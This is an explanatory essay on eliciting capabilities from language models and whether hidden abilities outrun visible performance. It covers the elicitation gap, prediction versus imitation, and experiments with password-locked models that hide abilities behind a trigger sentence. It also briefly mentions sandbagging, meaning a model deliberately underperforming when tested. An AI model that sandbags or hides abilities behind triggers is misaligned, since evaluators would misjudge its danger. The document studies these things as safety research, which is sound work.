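# Eliciting human-level performance from AI models, and what it implies for when dangerous capabilities appear

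## What it means to elicit human-level performance, and why the timing of danger depends on it

Elicitation is any procedure meant to make a trained AI model perform as well as it can. It includes writing a better prompt, giving the model tools, and training it further on examples of the work. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, need a good deal of elicitation because the first and largest stage of their training teaches them only to predict text. Developers then have to adapt these models to perform tasks, and if they do this badly, tests will underestimate what the models can do.

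Some writers on AI risk infer that a model whose visible work matches a skilled person's may already have unseen abilities far beyond any person's. Others think that visible and hidden ability rise more or less together. The dispute matters for predicting when AI systems will become dangerous and how much warning people would get.

### How developers make a model

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a passage of text, written mostly by people, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one in two, and 4.6 if it was one in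 a hundred. After trillions of such corrections, the developer has a base model, which continues documents. Given the first half of a complaint about faulty software, it will probably write a plausible second half, and it may never fix the software.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same penalty on a much smaller and more deliberately chosen set of texts. Developers collect prompts with good answers, which here are demonstrations written by people, and train the model to reproduce those answers. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the quantity to minimise as −E[log p(y|x)], where x is the prompt, y is the demonstrated answer, and E is an average over the demonstrations. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, describes SFT as still imitation, but with more weight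 on one group, the paid demonstrators. Scores on most tests go up, but Cunningham suspects that the model may also make less use of what experts wrote, because most of the paid demonstrators it copies are not experts.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers or actions, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from human ratings, usually through a second model trained to predict them, or from an automatic check such as running a program's tests. Cunningham thinks the use of human ratings is an important change, because the model now learns from how people judge answers rather than how they write them. In the essay *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei recommends using imitation first, until the model succeeds at least some of the time, and then letting it learn from its own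 attempts, because its strengths differ from a person's.

Li and Liu give the usual objective for RL on language models as

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀).

R is the score. The KL term measures how far the trained model q has moved from the starting model p₀, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. With a large β, training mostly shifts probability among answers that the starting model could already give. Researchers disagree about whether RL, as developers now practise it, also creates new abilities.

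### Latent capability and the elicitation gap

Suppose, for example, that an online shop's checkout program sometimes charges a customer twice. The task is to find and fix the fault in the code without breaking anything else. The figures that follow are invented.

A base model given the complaint and the code produces a working repair in 5 out of 100 attempts. A company fine-tunes it on programmers' demonstrations, and the rate rises to 40 in 100. That 40% is the model's elicited performance, meaning how well it does with the elicitation someone actually applied. Suppose a more careful effort, with better demonstrations and the chance to run the program before answering, would have brought the same model to 70% without teaching it any new programming. Then 70% is its latent capability, whether or not anyone makes that effort. The elicitation gap is the difference between the two, here 30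 percentage points.

Nobody can measure latent capability directly. Every test result is an elicited performance, so it gives a lower bound on what a model can do, while safety testers would like an upper bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reserves the word "elicitation" for procedures that put an upper bound on what a model might do in use, which is a much more demanding standard than trying hard. *The Elicitation Game*, a study that hides abilities in models and then tries to recover them, notes that people have sometimes drawn out latent capabilities long after a model's release, raising the earlier lower bound.

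The "without teaching it" part of the definition is hard to apply. If the company spent a year training the model on this one shop's code, some of the improvement would come from learning. A smaller intervention is less likely to have taught the model something new. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a pretrained model's initial performance gap. An adjustment that small carries very little information, so it is hard to see how it could teach a skill from nothing. Most real post-training is far larger, though, which makes it harder to distinguish drawing out a skill from teaching it.

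### Human level and far superhuman

Human level here means performing a stated task as well as a skilled professional, within stated time and resources. If competent programmers who are new to the shop's code repair the fault nine times in ten when given an hour, then a model that does the same is at human level on that task, though it may be very bad at others, such as negotiating with the shop's bank.

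Far superhuman performance means performing well beyond the best human experts. Being faster or cheaper is not enough, so a model that makes the same repair in ten seconds does not qualify. The checkout task leaves no room for far superhuman performance, because the best programmers already succeed almost every time. A task with more room would be finding faults in a large program that the best specialists have searched for months without success, an ability that would be as useful to a thief as to the shop.

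People use "superhuman" for much weaker performance. Cunningham distinguishes four grades by comparing the model's average squared error on a set of questions with different human baselines.

| Grade | The model's error is no greater than |
|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the individual people's errors |
| Medium | the error of the people's averaged answer |
| Strong | the error of the best single person |
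| Super-strong | the error of whichever person does best on each separate question |

The middle two have no fixed order, since a crowd's average may be better or worse than its best member. A model can reach the strong grade by being both a decent hydrologist and a decent entomologist, which perhaps no single person in the sample is. Far superhuman performance on a stated task is much nearer the last row. The choice of people also matters. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) calls pretrained models strongly superhuman on one task, where the human baseline was five recruited annotators who labelled 100 test examples. That baseline is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but beating it does not show that the models are better than the best experts.

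### Time, tools and attempts

These levels are meaningful only under specified conditions, and in the checkout example the number of attempts matters most. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The base model, with its 5% success rate, would therefore produce at least one good repair in 20 attempts about 64% of the time. That already makes it useful if the shop has tests that can identify a good repair, but otherwise a programmer must read 20 patches, most of them wrong.

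With unlimited attempts, even a very weak language model would eventually produce the repair, because it gives almost every string of text some tiny probability. The idea of capability would then no longer distinguish weak models from strong ones. Li and Liu address this with accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can produce within a realistic budget. Some behaviours are common on the first attempt, and others are rare but can be found with repeated sampling. Others require a long run of individually unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling will not reliably produce them.

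Even rewording a question gives a model another attempt at it. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines a model's latent maximum capability as the share of questions it answers correctly under at least one paraphrase, and its reliable capability as the share it answers correctly under all of them. The paper reports a substantial gap between latent maximum capability and accuracy on the original wording. The latent figure probably overstates the models' ability somewhat, because one lucky guess is enough for a question to count as correct.

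Giving people and AI agents the same number of hours does not necessarily give them the same number of tries. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that both have attempted, the agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the people did. One could equalise money instead, and let the model use as much computing as a professional's wages would buy, but then the result changes whenever computing gets cheaper.

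Tools matter for a similar reason. A model that can run the checkout program and see it fail has an easier job than one that can only read the code. Frontier models now usually work inside scaffolding, software that lets them run commands, keep notes and try again, so a score measures the model and the scaffolding together. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, says that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation applies only to one testing configuration.

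### The worrying argument

With these terms in place, the alarming inference can be set out in steps.

1. Predicting or imitating people well takes more than human ability.
2. Later training only brings out, and imperfectly, what pretraining put into the model.
3. So by the time displayed performance reaches human level, latent capability is far above it.
4. Someone or something can use that latent capability for harm.

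Hence danger comes before visible human-level usefulness.

This argument is a reconstruction from several years of forum posts and replies, and some of the people who wrote them would not accept all of it. The first premise draws most on the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a person's next words is harder than being that person.

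One speculative picture of a base model shows how the first two premises could fit together. It comes from *What kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn*, a list of guesses that Joar Skalse and a co-author say they put together in under an hour. In this picture, the model has superhuman general knowledge of the world and a separate component that works out what a given writer would know, believe and say. Such a model would sound like a person because the text calls for one, but it would be more capable than any of its answers showed.

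The inventors of the same picture thought that RL might simply set the component to "knows everything, very rational" and so release the superhuman behaviour. Displayed performance would then visibly jump past human level. The worrying argument needs elicitation that is good enough to bring a model up to human level but too poor to reveal abilities beyond that. Its defenders have reason to expect this, since human demonstrators cannot demonstrate what no human can do, and human graders may fail to recognise it.

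The word "far" in the third premise also needs support. By definition, when displayed performance reaches human level, latent capability exceeds human level by the size of the elicitation gap. If the gap is small at that point, the model is only slightly better than it looks, and the argument loses most of its force.

On the fourth premise, the argument requires somebody who elicits better than the developer's testers did, because an ability that no one can draw out harms no one. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, names two candidates in explaining why evaluations should include a safety margin. The developer itself may go on improving the model before the next round of tests, and malicious or reckless outsiders may also draw more out of it, particularly if they steal the weights (the file of parameters that is the model). Outsiders don't need to steal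 the weights if a company publishes them. *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* warned of such a case after OpenAI had trained its o1 model to reason at length before answering. A company might decide to publish a base model because of what it could do without that training, and others could add the training later, when nobody could recall the weights.

The "something" in the premise is the model itself, which could show capabilities that testing missed without any outsider discovering how to elicit them. Redwood Research distinguishes elicitation that simulates a human adversary from elicitation that simulates the model's own behaviour in deployment, where unfamiliar inputs might bring out capabilities that the tests did not. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability when it recognises a test.

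*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* uses "overhang" to mean untapped ability, and attributes it to companies racing to build the next model before they have studied the current one. Many safety plans rest on red lines, levels of measured ability at which a developer promises to add protections or stop. The paper concludes that if the overhang is large, a model's untapped abilities may be well past a red line by the time a test shows that the model has reached it.

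### The opposing view

The opposing view is that displayed and latent ability pass human level at about the same time, because demonstrations and RL either recover most of the relevant ability or build it. These two versions differ on what pretraining supplies.

On the first view, pretraining gives models a great deal of ability, and developers have become good at eliciting it. A long reply to the overhang essay, written after the release of GPT-5, takes this position. Its author thinks that RL has drawn out much more of the easily reached ability than earlier methods did, at least on the kinds of tasks developers train on. Performance may well lag on messy real-world work, where success is hard to score. But one can bound the shortfall by assuming that the model could do as well on messy work as it does on the tasks it trained on, and the author finds this bound not too frightening. Spending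 far more computing on each answer might reveal the abilities of models 6 to 12 months ahead, but it would be too expensive to be practical.

Redwood Research, which is otherwise wary of relying on elicitation, gives a reason to favour this form. A person can spend a week preparing or checking something that an AI agent produces in five minutes, so human demonstrations and grades may remain good enough until a model is highly superhuman, which is later than the worrying argument requires.

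On the second form, pretraining produces something like a large collection of separate imitations of people, with no great hidden store of ability. Skalse and his co-author also list this possibility, under which fine-tuning gets you only a slightly different human. Anything beyond the human range must then come from practice through RL, which builds an ability by scoring the model's attempts at it. The developer sees the success rate rise as the skill forms, so the skill is unlikely to get far ahead of the evidence for it.

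Both forms are consistent with some gap, and neither implies that a human-level system is safe. The disagreement is over how large the gap is around human level. Another reply to the overhang essay puts this more concretely, as the question of whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could perform at today's level with maximum elicitation. Someone who holds the worrying view should expect them to come close, at least on some dangerous tasks.

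The disagreement matters to forecasters because they usually estimate when AI will become dangerous by extending the trend in displayed performance to the date it reaches human level. On the worrying view, the danger would arrive before that date, while the measurements still looked reassuring. On the opposing view, the trend gives roughly the right date, and governments and companies can tie their precautions to it.

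## Does imitating a human require more than human ability?

The worrying argument starts from the claim that predicting or imitating people well takes more than human ability. Whether this is true depends on the meaning of "imitating", a word people use for three tasks of very different difficulty.

A model could try to match a programmer repairing a shop's checkout program in three ways. It could try to predict exactly what she will write, including her variable names, comments and typing mistakes. It does this well if it gives high probability to the text she goes on to write. It could instead try to write a repair that her colleagues can't tell from her own work. This leaves more freedom, because she might have written any of many patches and the model needs to produce only one of them. Or it could try to match her results, repairing the fault nine times in ten by any method, even if the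 code is obviously machine-written.

Pretraining trains a model to predict text exactly, while a company that wants its checkout fixed cares about results. The premise that imitating a human requires more than human ability is most plausible for exact prediction. But the worrying argument works only if the premise also implies something about a model whose results are no better than a human's.

### Why prediction can be harder than writing

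In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues that predicting text exactly can take more ability than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Writing the page is easy, because the writer can pick the primes and multiply them. A language model reads each line from left to right, so it has to factor the product to predict what follows. Given 3,233, it would have to find 53 and 61, which takes a little work. Nobody knows a practical way to factor the product when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

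Hash functions are a similar example. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters that is quick to compute but impractical to reverse. Anyone can publish a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from, but predicting the text from the hash would mean breaking the function. In both examples, the writer produced things in a different order from the one on the page. Tom Shlomi, a commenter on the post, points out that this happens in ordinary texts too, since they often describe an outcome before the events that led to it.

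Yudkowsky's other cases are less contrived. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model has to predict the outcome of an experiment, which the researchers themselves may have been unable to foresee. To predict the mistakes people make in conversation, it has to know the speakers well enough to tell which ones they will make. An actress could reproduce those mistakes on stage without being prone to them herself. People also spend hours or days on some of what they write, whereas a model has to predict each token in one pass through its layers, which Yudkowsky puts at perhaps 200 steps for GPT-4. He concludes that predicting human text is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models trained to do it came to think as humans do.

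These cases refute the idea that a model trained on human writing can never become more capable than the people who wrote it. Jan Kulveit and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers who criticised the post, both accept this. A later comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* defends the argument as a claim about incentives: the training penalty keeps falling as predictions improve beyond human ability, so training never stops favouring improvement. This is probably the best reading, but it is weaker than the premise. It shows only that a model has room to improve beyond human level, and the model may become useful long before it does so.

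### What a limited learner picks up

Kulveit objects that one can infer very little about a learner from the difficulty of its task. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, for example, without having the abilities they would need to succeed. Human brains also work partly by predicting sensory input, which Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls a very close analogue of next-token prediction. Predicting that input perfectly would require understanding everything observable, including the particle collisions that physicists study at the Large Hadron Collider. Human brains work despite falling far short of that understanding.

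Kulveit's objection depends on how a learner uses its limited capacity. Some invented figures illustrate why factoring would get very little of it. Suppose that one token in ten million of the training text is a digit that the model could get only by factoring a large number. Guessing among ten digits adds a penalty of ln 10, about 2.3, each time, so a perfect ability to factor would lower the average penalty by about 0.0000002. Making the correct word 1% more probable on one token in 20 would lower it by about 0.0005, some 2,000 times as much. A small model will learn the improvement on common words. As models grow, rarer patterns become worth learning, so Kulveit's objection applies better to what a model learns first than to what it could ever learn.

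Mistakes can be predicted in much the same way. If the programmer habitually forgets to handle refunds, the easiest way to predict the omission may be to work through the task as she does and forget them too. Her random slips aren't worth predicting individually, because a model loses little by giving each one a small probability. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that listens to someone inventing nonsense words and gives 20% probability to the correct next one. Kulveit thinks such a mind would be far beyond superintelligence, and so a poor guide to language models.

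Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that models will think in ways very unlike people and would, in the limit, become much smarter. But he asks whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say, or *by* predicting it. To test this, one could ask a model directly how a news story will turn out, then have it predict the words of a person reasoning about the story step by step. If the forecast is better with the reasoning, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people take. In 2023 Christiano thought each method had advantages, since models had learned things about news stories that people do not know, but he expected the copied reasoning to be more useful for most economically valuable work.

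His distinction matters for how much of a model's ability could be hidden. A model that reasons in order to predict has its abilities before it imitates anyone, and they could be well above anything it shows. A model that reasons via prediction has to write out its steps, so a developer who lets it write at length can see most of what it can do. The models that developers have since trained to reason before answering fit Christiano's guess fairly well, though they could still have further ability that doesn't appear in what they write.

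Christiano also doubts that a task can be called hard without saying how well it has to be done. He imagines a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the time by guessing. He suspects that predicting text as well as GPT-4 does is much easier than matching humans at the things humans do.

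### People and models at next-token prediction

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people play a game with passages of web text. The player guessed the next token, saw the right answer, and moved on to the next one. Over 18,530 guesses, the players averaged 29% accuracy, against 56% for GPT-3. Even the smallest model in the comparison, with 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice helped little, as the seven players who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

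Some of the players' deficit may come from the tokens, which are often fragments of words that people never think about separately. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens.

The top guess doesn't show how a predictor spreads its probability over the other candidates, so the researchers ran another game to estimate people's perplexity. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average penalty in bits, and a perplexity of 12 means as much uncertainty as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. Nobody can state a probability for each of some 50,000 possible tokens, so 54 people saw the real next token beside one that a small model had generated, and chose how likely each was to be the real one. If a person finds two rivals half as likely as the true token and every other token impossible, the relative weights add up to 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, so the person's probability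 for the true token is one in two. The researchers estimated such sums from a sample of rivals.

People again did worse than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. This estimate is rough because some players found the scoring hard to follow, and the method penalises people who are bad at stating probabilities even if they are good at language.

In 2022 these small models still wrote much less coherently than people, and most researchers considered even the larger ones subhuman at answering questions and writing code. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, which takes very broad knowledge. The training penalty also counts every token equally. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gives the example of a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya. People care whether the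 model can predict "Kenya", but predicting "capital" after "the" reduces the penalty just as much.

Models thus became better than people at exact prediction while they were still weak at nearly everything else and could barely write a coherent page. Treating superhuman prediction as a sign of hidden superhuman ability would have led to a false alarm.

Later work helps explain where the advantage comes from. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, review studies that use language models to explain how long people take to read each word. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. Since then the relationship has reversed, because words are much more predictable to the newer models than to readers.

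Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. A child encounters at most 100 million words of English by age 12, while Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. Such a model is much more likely than a typical reader to expect "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". It can also retrieve a word from thousands of words earlier that most readers would have forgotten. The evidence for the role of long-term memory is still mostly correlational, but the mismatch over proper names is worse in larger models, as this explanation would predict.

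A model that is superhuman at predicting text can still be mediocre at predicting which word people would choose to continue a sentence. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) tested models on 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as one about what a man who hated bees feared encountering. At least 100 people had typed a next word for each. Larger models matched these answers better, but even the best model gave a probability of only about 25% to words that three in four people had chosen. The largest model in the study has just 2.8 billion parameters, so a frontier model might do better. Part of the mismatch may also exist because people finish test sentences differently from how they write for the web.

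So predicting human text exactly does require more than human ability, but the models in these studies surpassed humans mostly in memory and breadth of knowledge. None of the studies tested whether a model reasons better than it writes. That more dangerous kind of hidden ability remains possible, but superhuman prediction is poor evidence for it.

### Passing for a person

Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar claim about indistinguishable behaviour in a critique of Christiano's safety research that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published. He calls exact imitation "a bigger ask than superior capability". He argues that beating the Go master Shuusaku would be easier than playing so much like him that a scholar could not tell the difference. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper, because imitating it takes the calculator's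 abilities in addition to the person's own.

By the same reasoning, a machine that passed the strictest form of the Turing test would need, in addition to its own abilities, every human ability a judge could test in the time allowed. Yudkowsky thinks such a machine would probably be smarter than any human on Earth.

How much this shows depends on the judge. A colleague who reads a single patch is easy to satisfy, and chess models that imitate players of a given rating face a stricter but still narrow test. A judge who can ask anything for a week is much harder to fool, because a single thing the machine can't do as a person would gives it away. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he totally agreed, and that he therefore did not intend to rely on perfect imitation.

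Yudkowsky also concluded that if perfect imitation takes such a powerful system, people will be able to build dangerous AI some time before they can build perfect imitators. This resembles the worrying argument, except that it places the danger before perfect imitation rather than before human-level usefulness. The two claims are equivalent only if a machine must imitate people perfectly to do their work.

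### A robot that can only work slowly

Imitating a human need not require more than human ability, as an example from Christiano's essay *Against mimicry* shows. A person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but needs ten seconds. It can also knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does.

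Suppose the robot must either always fail or always stack slowly. If it always fails, it matches the person in 5% of trials. If it always stacks slowly, it never matches the person, because the person never stacks slowly.

KL divergence, the measure of distance in the RL objective given earlier, gives the same ranking. KL(robot ‖ human) is the logarithm of the ratio of the robot's probability of an outcome to the human's, averaged over the outcomes the robot produces. A robot that always fails has a divergence of ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A robot that always stacks slowly has infinite divergence, because the human's probability of stacking slowly is zero. A judge who sees a single trial, and knows it is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, is also slightly less accurate when the robot is the one that always fails.

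| What the robot does | Agreement with the human | KL(robot ‖ human) | Judge's best accuracy | Piles stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | about 3.0 | 97.5% | 0% |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | 100% | 100% |

The robot that never stacks anything is the best mimic on all three measures of likeness. Even occasional slow stacking would make the divergence infinite.

Pretraining and SFT measure the divergence in the other direction, averaging over what the human does, but this also gives the robot no reason to stack slowly. The human mostly stacks quickly, which the robot cannot do, so the divergence is infinite whatever the robot chooses. If the robot could manage a quick stack once in 100 tries, it would minimize the divergence by always trying to stack quickly and failing 99 times out of 100. Slow stacking would get no weight, because it never appears in the demonstrations.

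In this example, the robot needs speed to imitate the person exactly but not to stack competently, so rewarding the outcome removes the need for speed. If the robot scores 1 for a finished pile and 0 otherwise, always stacking slowly scores 1 on average, compared with 0.95 for the person and 0 for the best mimic.

In practice, the KL term in the usual RL objective often keeps some of the demand to imitate. Suppose stacking earns a reward of 1 and training starts from the mimic, which by accident stacks slowly once in 10,000 tries. Always stacking slowly then has a KL divergence from the mimic of ln 10,000, about 9.2. With a KL weight of β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.46, so a robot that always stacks slowly scores 0.54, while one that keeps failing scores about 0, and training will favour stacking. With β = 0.2, the penalty is about 1.8, which exceeds the reward, so the robot will keep failing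 nearly every time.

This example gives the worrying argument some support. A developer who had seen only the mimic would put its success rate at 0%, and changing the training objective could raise it to 100%, because imitation had hidden a real ability. But the ability is ordinary block-stacking, slower than a person's, so a very large elicitation gap can exist without superhuman ability.

Something similar could happen with text. A person who works out 2,417 × 2,899 on scrap paper may publish only the answer, 7,006,883. A model trained to predict that page has to give the answer without writing out the steps. If it can do the multiplication only in written steps, it will probably produce a plausible but wrong number. Training that rewards correct answers instead would let the model write out the steps first.

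Demonstrators can also adapt to the learner. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a companion essay, proposes that the person perform the task in a way the machine can copy, while another AI system tries to tell the person's performance from the machine's. In the stacking example, the person would slow down. The method can teach only what lies in the "intersection" of their abilities, which may be less than either has alone. If the person can move only by walking and the machine only by crawling, they share no way of moving, so the method cannot teach the machine to move.

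### Whether a strong imitator would be dangerous

Even if imitating people well takes great ability, the imitator may never use that ability for harm. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did gain it. A machine that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a person. Cohen and Hutter think an advanced imitator is very unlikely to do this, because it will probably imitate well.

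Cohen and Hutter then reply to several arguments for the opposite conclusion, including two that they trace to Yudkowsky. The earlier one, from 2008, is that predicting well involves choosing what to attend to, so an imitator may contain a part that directs its attention with the goal of accuracy. That part might discover that it could predict better if it controlled all the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that the part has only ever seen its choices have effects inside the computation. The simplest explanation of its experience is that they have effects only there, so it would have no reason to think that it could affect the outside world.

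The 2023 argument is that a model that can simulate people pursuing goals must itself be able to pursue goals, and may use that ability to gain control. Cohen and Hutter distinguish human planning, which is a bit lazy and usually good enough, from planning that would use every available resource. Only human planning helps to predict humans. They add that a model can simulate a plan without carrying it out. For example, it can work out which emails a person would send without sending any.

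They give a related answer to Krueger, who suggested in 2019 that an imitator might mistakenly learn to "achieve the goal optimally" because that is a simpler pattern than "achieve it as a human would". No person in the training data has ever tried to take over the world just to be sure of finishing an ordinary task. A model that expected people to do so would predict them badly, and training would correct it.

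These replies are fairly persuasive for a model that imitates people very well. *Against mimicry* gives a reason to doubt that real models will imitate that well, because most realistic systems can't match people exactly in any rich domain. Their behavior then depends on how they approximate a goal they can't reach. The stacking robot's approximation was harmless only by luck.

The defence also doesn't cover an outsider who takes a strong imitator and trains it further, and Cohen and Hutter do not extend it to RL, where a system chooses actions for the reward they bring. Once developers train a model with RL, the penalty for moving away from its starting point is much of what keeps its behaviour close to a human's. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) describes this kind of constraint as a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophic behaviour, though one that sacrifices the highest-scoring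 behaviour.

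## What training on human demonstrations can and cannot bring out

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also trains a model to imitate people, but the developer chooses which people. The worrying argument holds only if this training brings a model up to human level while leaving much greater abilities hidden. Whether that can happen depends mostly on how good the demonstrators are compared with the model.

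### What SFT aims at

SFT minimises L = −E[log p(y|x)], the average penalty on the demonstrated answers y to the prompts x. This penalty falls whenever a demonstrated answer becomes more probable, whether or not the answer is correct. An equivalent form makes the consequence clearer:

L = H(demonstrators) + KL(demonstrators ‖ model).

The entropy H measures how unpredictable the demonstrators' answers are, and training can't change it. The KL term is zero only when the model gives every answer as often as the demonstrators do. With unlimited demonstrations and training, SFT would therefore produce a model that copies the demonstrators, including their mistakes.

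Suppose that nine in ten programmers repair the checkout fault correctly, and the tenth forgets about refunds. A model that matches them, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, has an average penalty of 0.33. A better model, which gives the correct repair a probability of 0.99, has a higher average penalty of 0.47, because it gives the tenth programmer's patch a probability of only 0.01. SFT reduces the average penalty, so it would make the better model forget about refunds more often.

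A developer can avoid copying some of the demonstrators' mistakes by always taking the model's most probable answer. In the example, that answer is the correct repair, so the model outperforms the people it learned from. This works when demonstrators make different mistakes, but not when most of them make the same one.

Real SFT also stops long before it produces a perfect copy. Its effect on a model depends on which changes are easiest to make, and that depends on what the model could already do.

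### Picking out an ability or teaching one

Three examples of a customer complaint followed by a working patch contain almost no information about programming. They can still greatly improve a base model's output, because they show that a complaint should be followed by a patch rather than by another complaint. A model that was never trained on a company's in-house programming language, however, might need thousands of examples to learn it.

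Before training, the two cases can look identical, since a model may fail equally often at a task it has never learned and at one it could do if prompted differently. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose telling them apart by how much information the model absorbs during training. Their measure is

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_test),

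where ℓᵢ is the model's penalty on example i just before it trains on that example, and L_test is the finished model's average penalty on new examples.

The paper explains EDL with two people who hold identical copies of a model. One must send the other the answers to a list of questions. An answer that the model already predicts well takes few bits to send. After each answer, both people train their copies on it. EDL is the total number of bits sent, minus the number it would take to send as many new answers using the fully trained model.

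An invented example shows how much the two cases can differ. Suppose a developer has 1,000 demonstrations, and the penalty starts at 2 nats per example and ends at 0.2. If the model already had the ability, the penalty might drop to 0.2 after five examples, so the total penalty above that final level would be 5 × 1.8 = 9 nats, or about 13 bits. If the model has to learn the skill, and the penalty falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, the same total is about 900 nats, or 1,300 bits.

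This measure can be misleading. Part of the early drop usually comes from learning the format of the answers. Training on random labels also gives a total near zero, because there is nothing to learn. A single example can sometimes reveal a lot about the rule behind the data, so learning from a few examples doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. But when a handful of examples produces a large and general improvement, prior ability is by far the most likely explanation.

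### Abilities hidden behind a password

Natural cases of hidden ability are hard to study because researchers know of few and can't tell in advance how much ability is hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024).

Researchers trained a capable model on two sets of examples. In one, a particular sentence appeared before and after the question, and the answer came from a strong model. In the other, that sentence was missing, and the answer came from a much weaker model. The sentence worked as a password for strong answers. To keep other odd sentences from also producing strong answers, the researchers put a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, into 80% of the prompts paired with weak answers.

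The resulting model performed badly unless the prompt contained the password, and its score with the password measured how much ability there was to recover. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model without the password, on problems held out from the locking stage. The demonstrations came from GPT-4 for coding and mathematics, and from reference answers for the other two tasks.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Recovery with good demonstrations |
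|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Nearly full, and often mostly from one demonstration |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Pythia 1B | Nearly full, and often mostly from one demonstration |
| Explaining faults in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Fast, but well short of full |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | Nearly full, after a few hundred demonstrations |

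On the tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions probably needed more demonstrations because each answer is a single letter, which contains less information and is easier to memorise.

A single demonstration here means one text that the model trained on at least 256 times. The researchers chose the number of repetitions that gave the best test results, which probably makes the method look a little better than it is. Even so, one worked example can't teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out ability the model already had.

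The exception was explaining faults in code. The strong model for this task had learned partly through RL, and its explanations were better than those of any model trained to copy the reference explanations. When the researchers used the strong model's explanations as demonstrations instead, the locked model recovered nearly all of its lost performance. Correct demonstrations can therefore fall short when the model cannot imitate them well.

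### Transfer to other locked abilities

Evaluators rarely have demonstrations of everything a model might do, so it matters whether unlocking one ability unlocks others. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single area and tested them on the rest. In mathematics, demonstrations from algebra, geometry or number problems each worked as well as a mixture. On MMLU, the transfer was usually strong but varied between subjects. The researchers also locked one model on both coding and mathematics, and demonstrations of either restored both abilities.

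This held even when each area had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. The researchers suggest that the model still represents giving correct answers in general more prominently than giving correct answers in biology. If so, training that makes correct biology answers more likely will tend to affect its answers in other areas too.

The same generality also made the lock harder to remove. In another test, the researchers left one area out of the locking, hoping that demonstrations from it would unlock the model more easily. The lock spread to that area anyway, and demonstrations from it worked no faster than others.

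### Poor demonstrations, or none

Low-quality demonstrations gave much worse results. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, which was often wrong, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below the level it reached with the password. Adding more of these demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions one can draw from evaluations like the one Anthropic ran on Claude 3, which elicited some dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning on the output of an earlier Claude.

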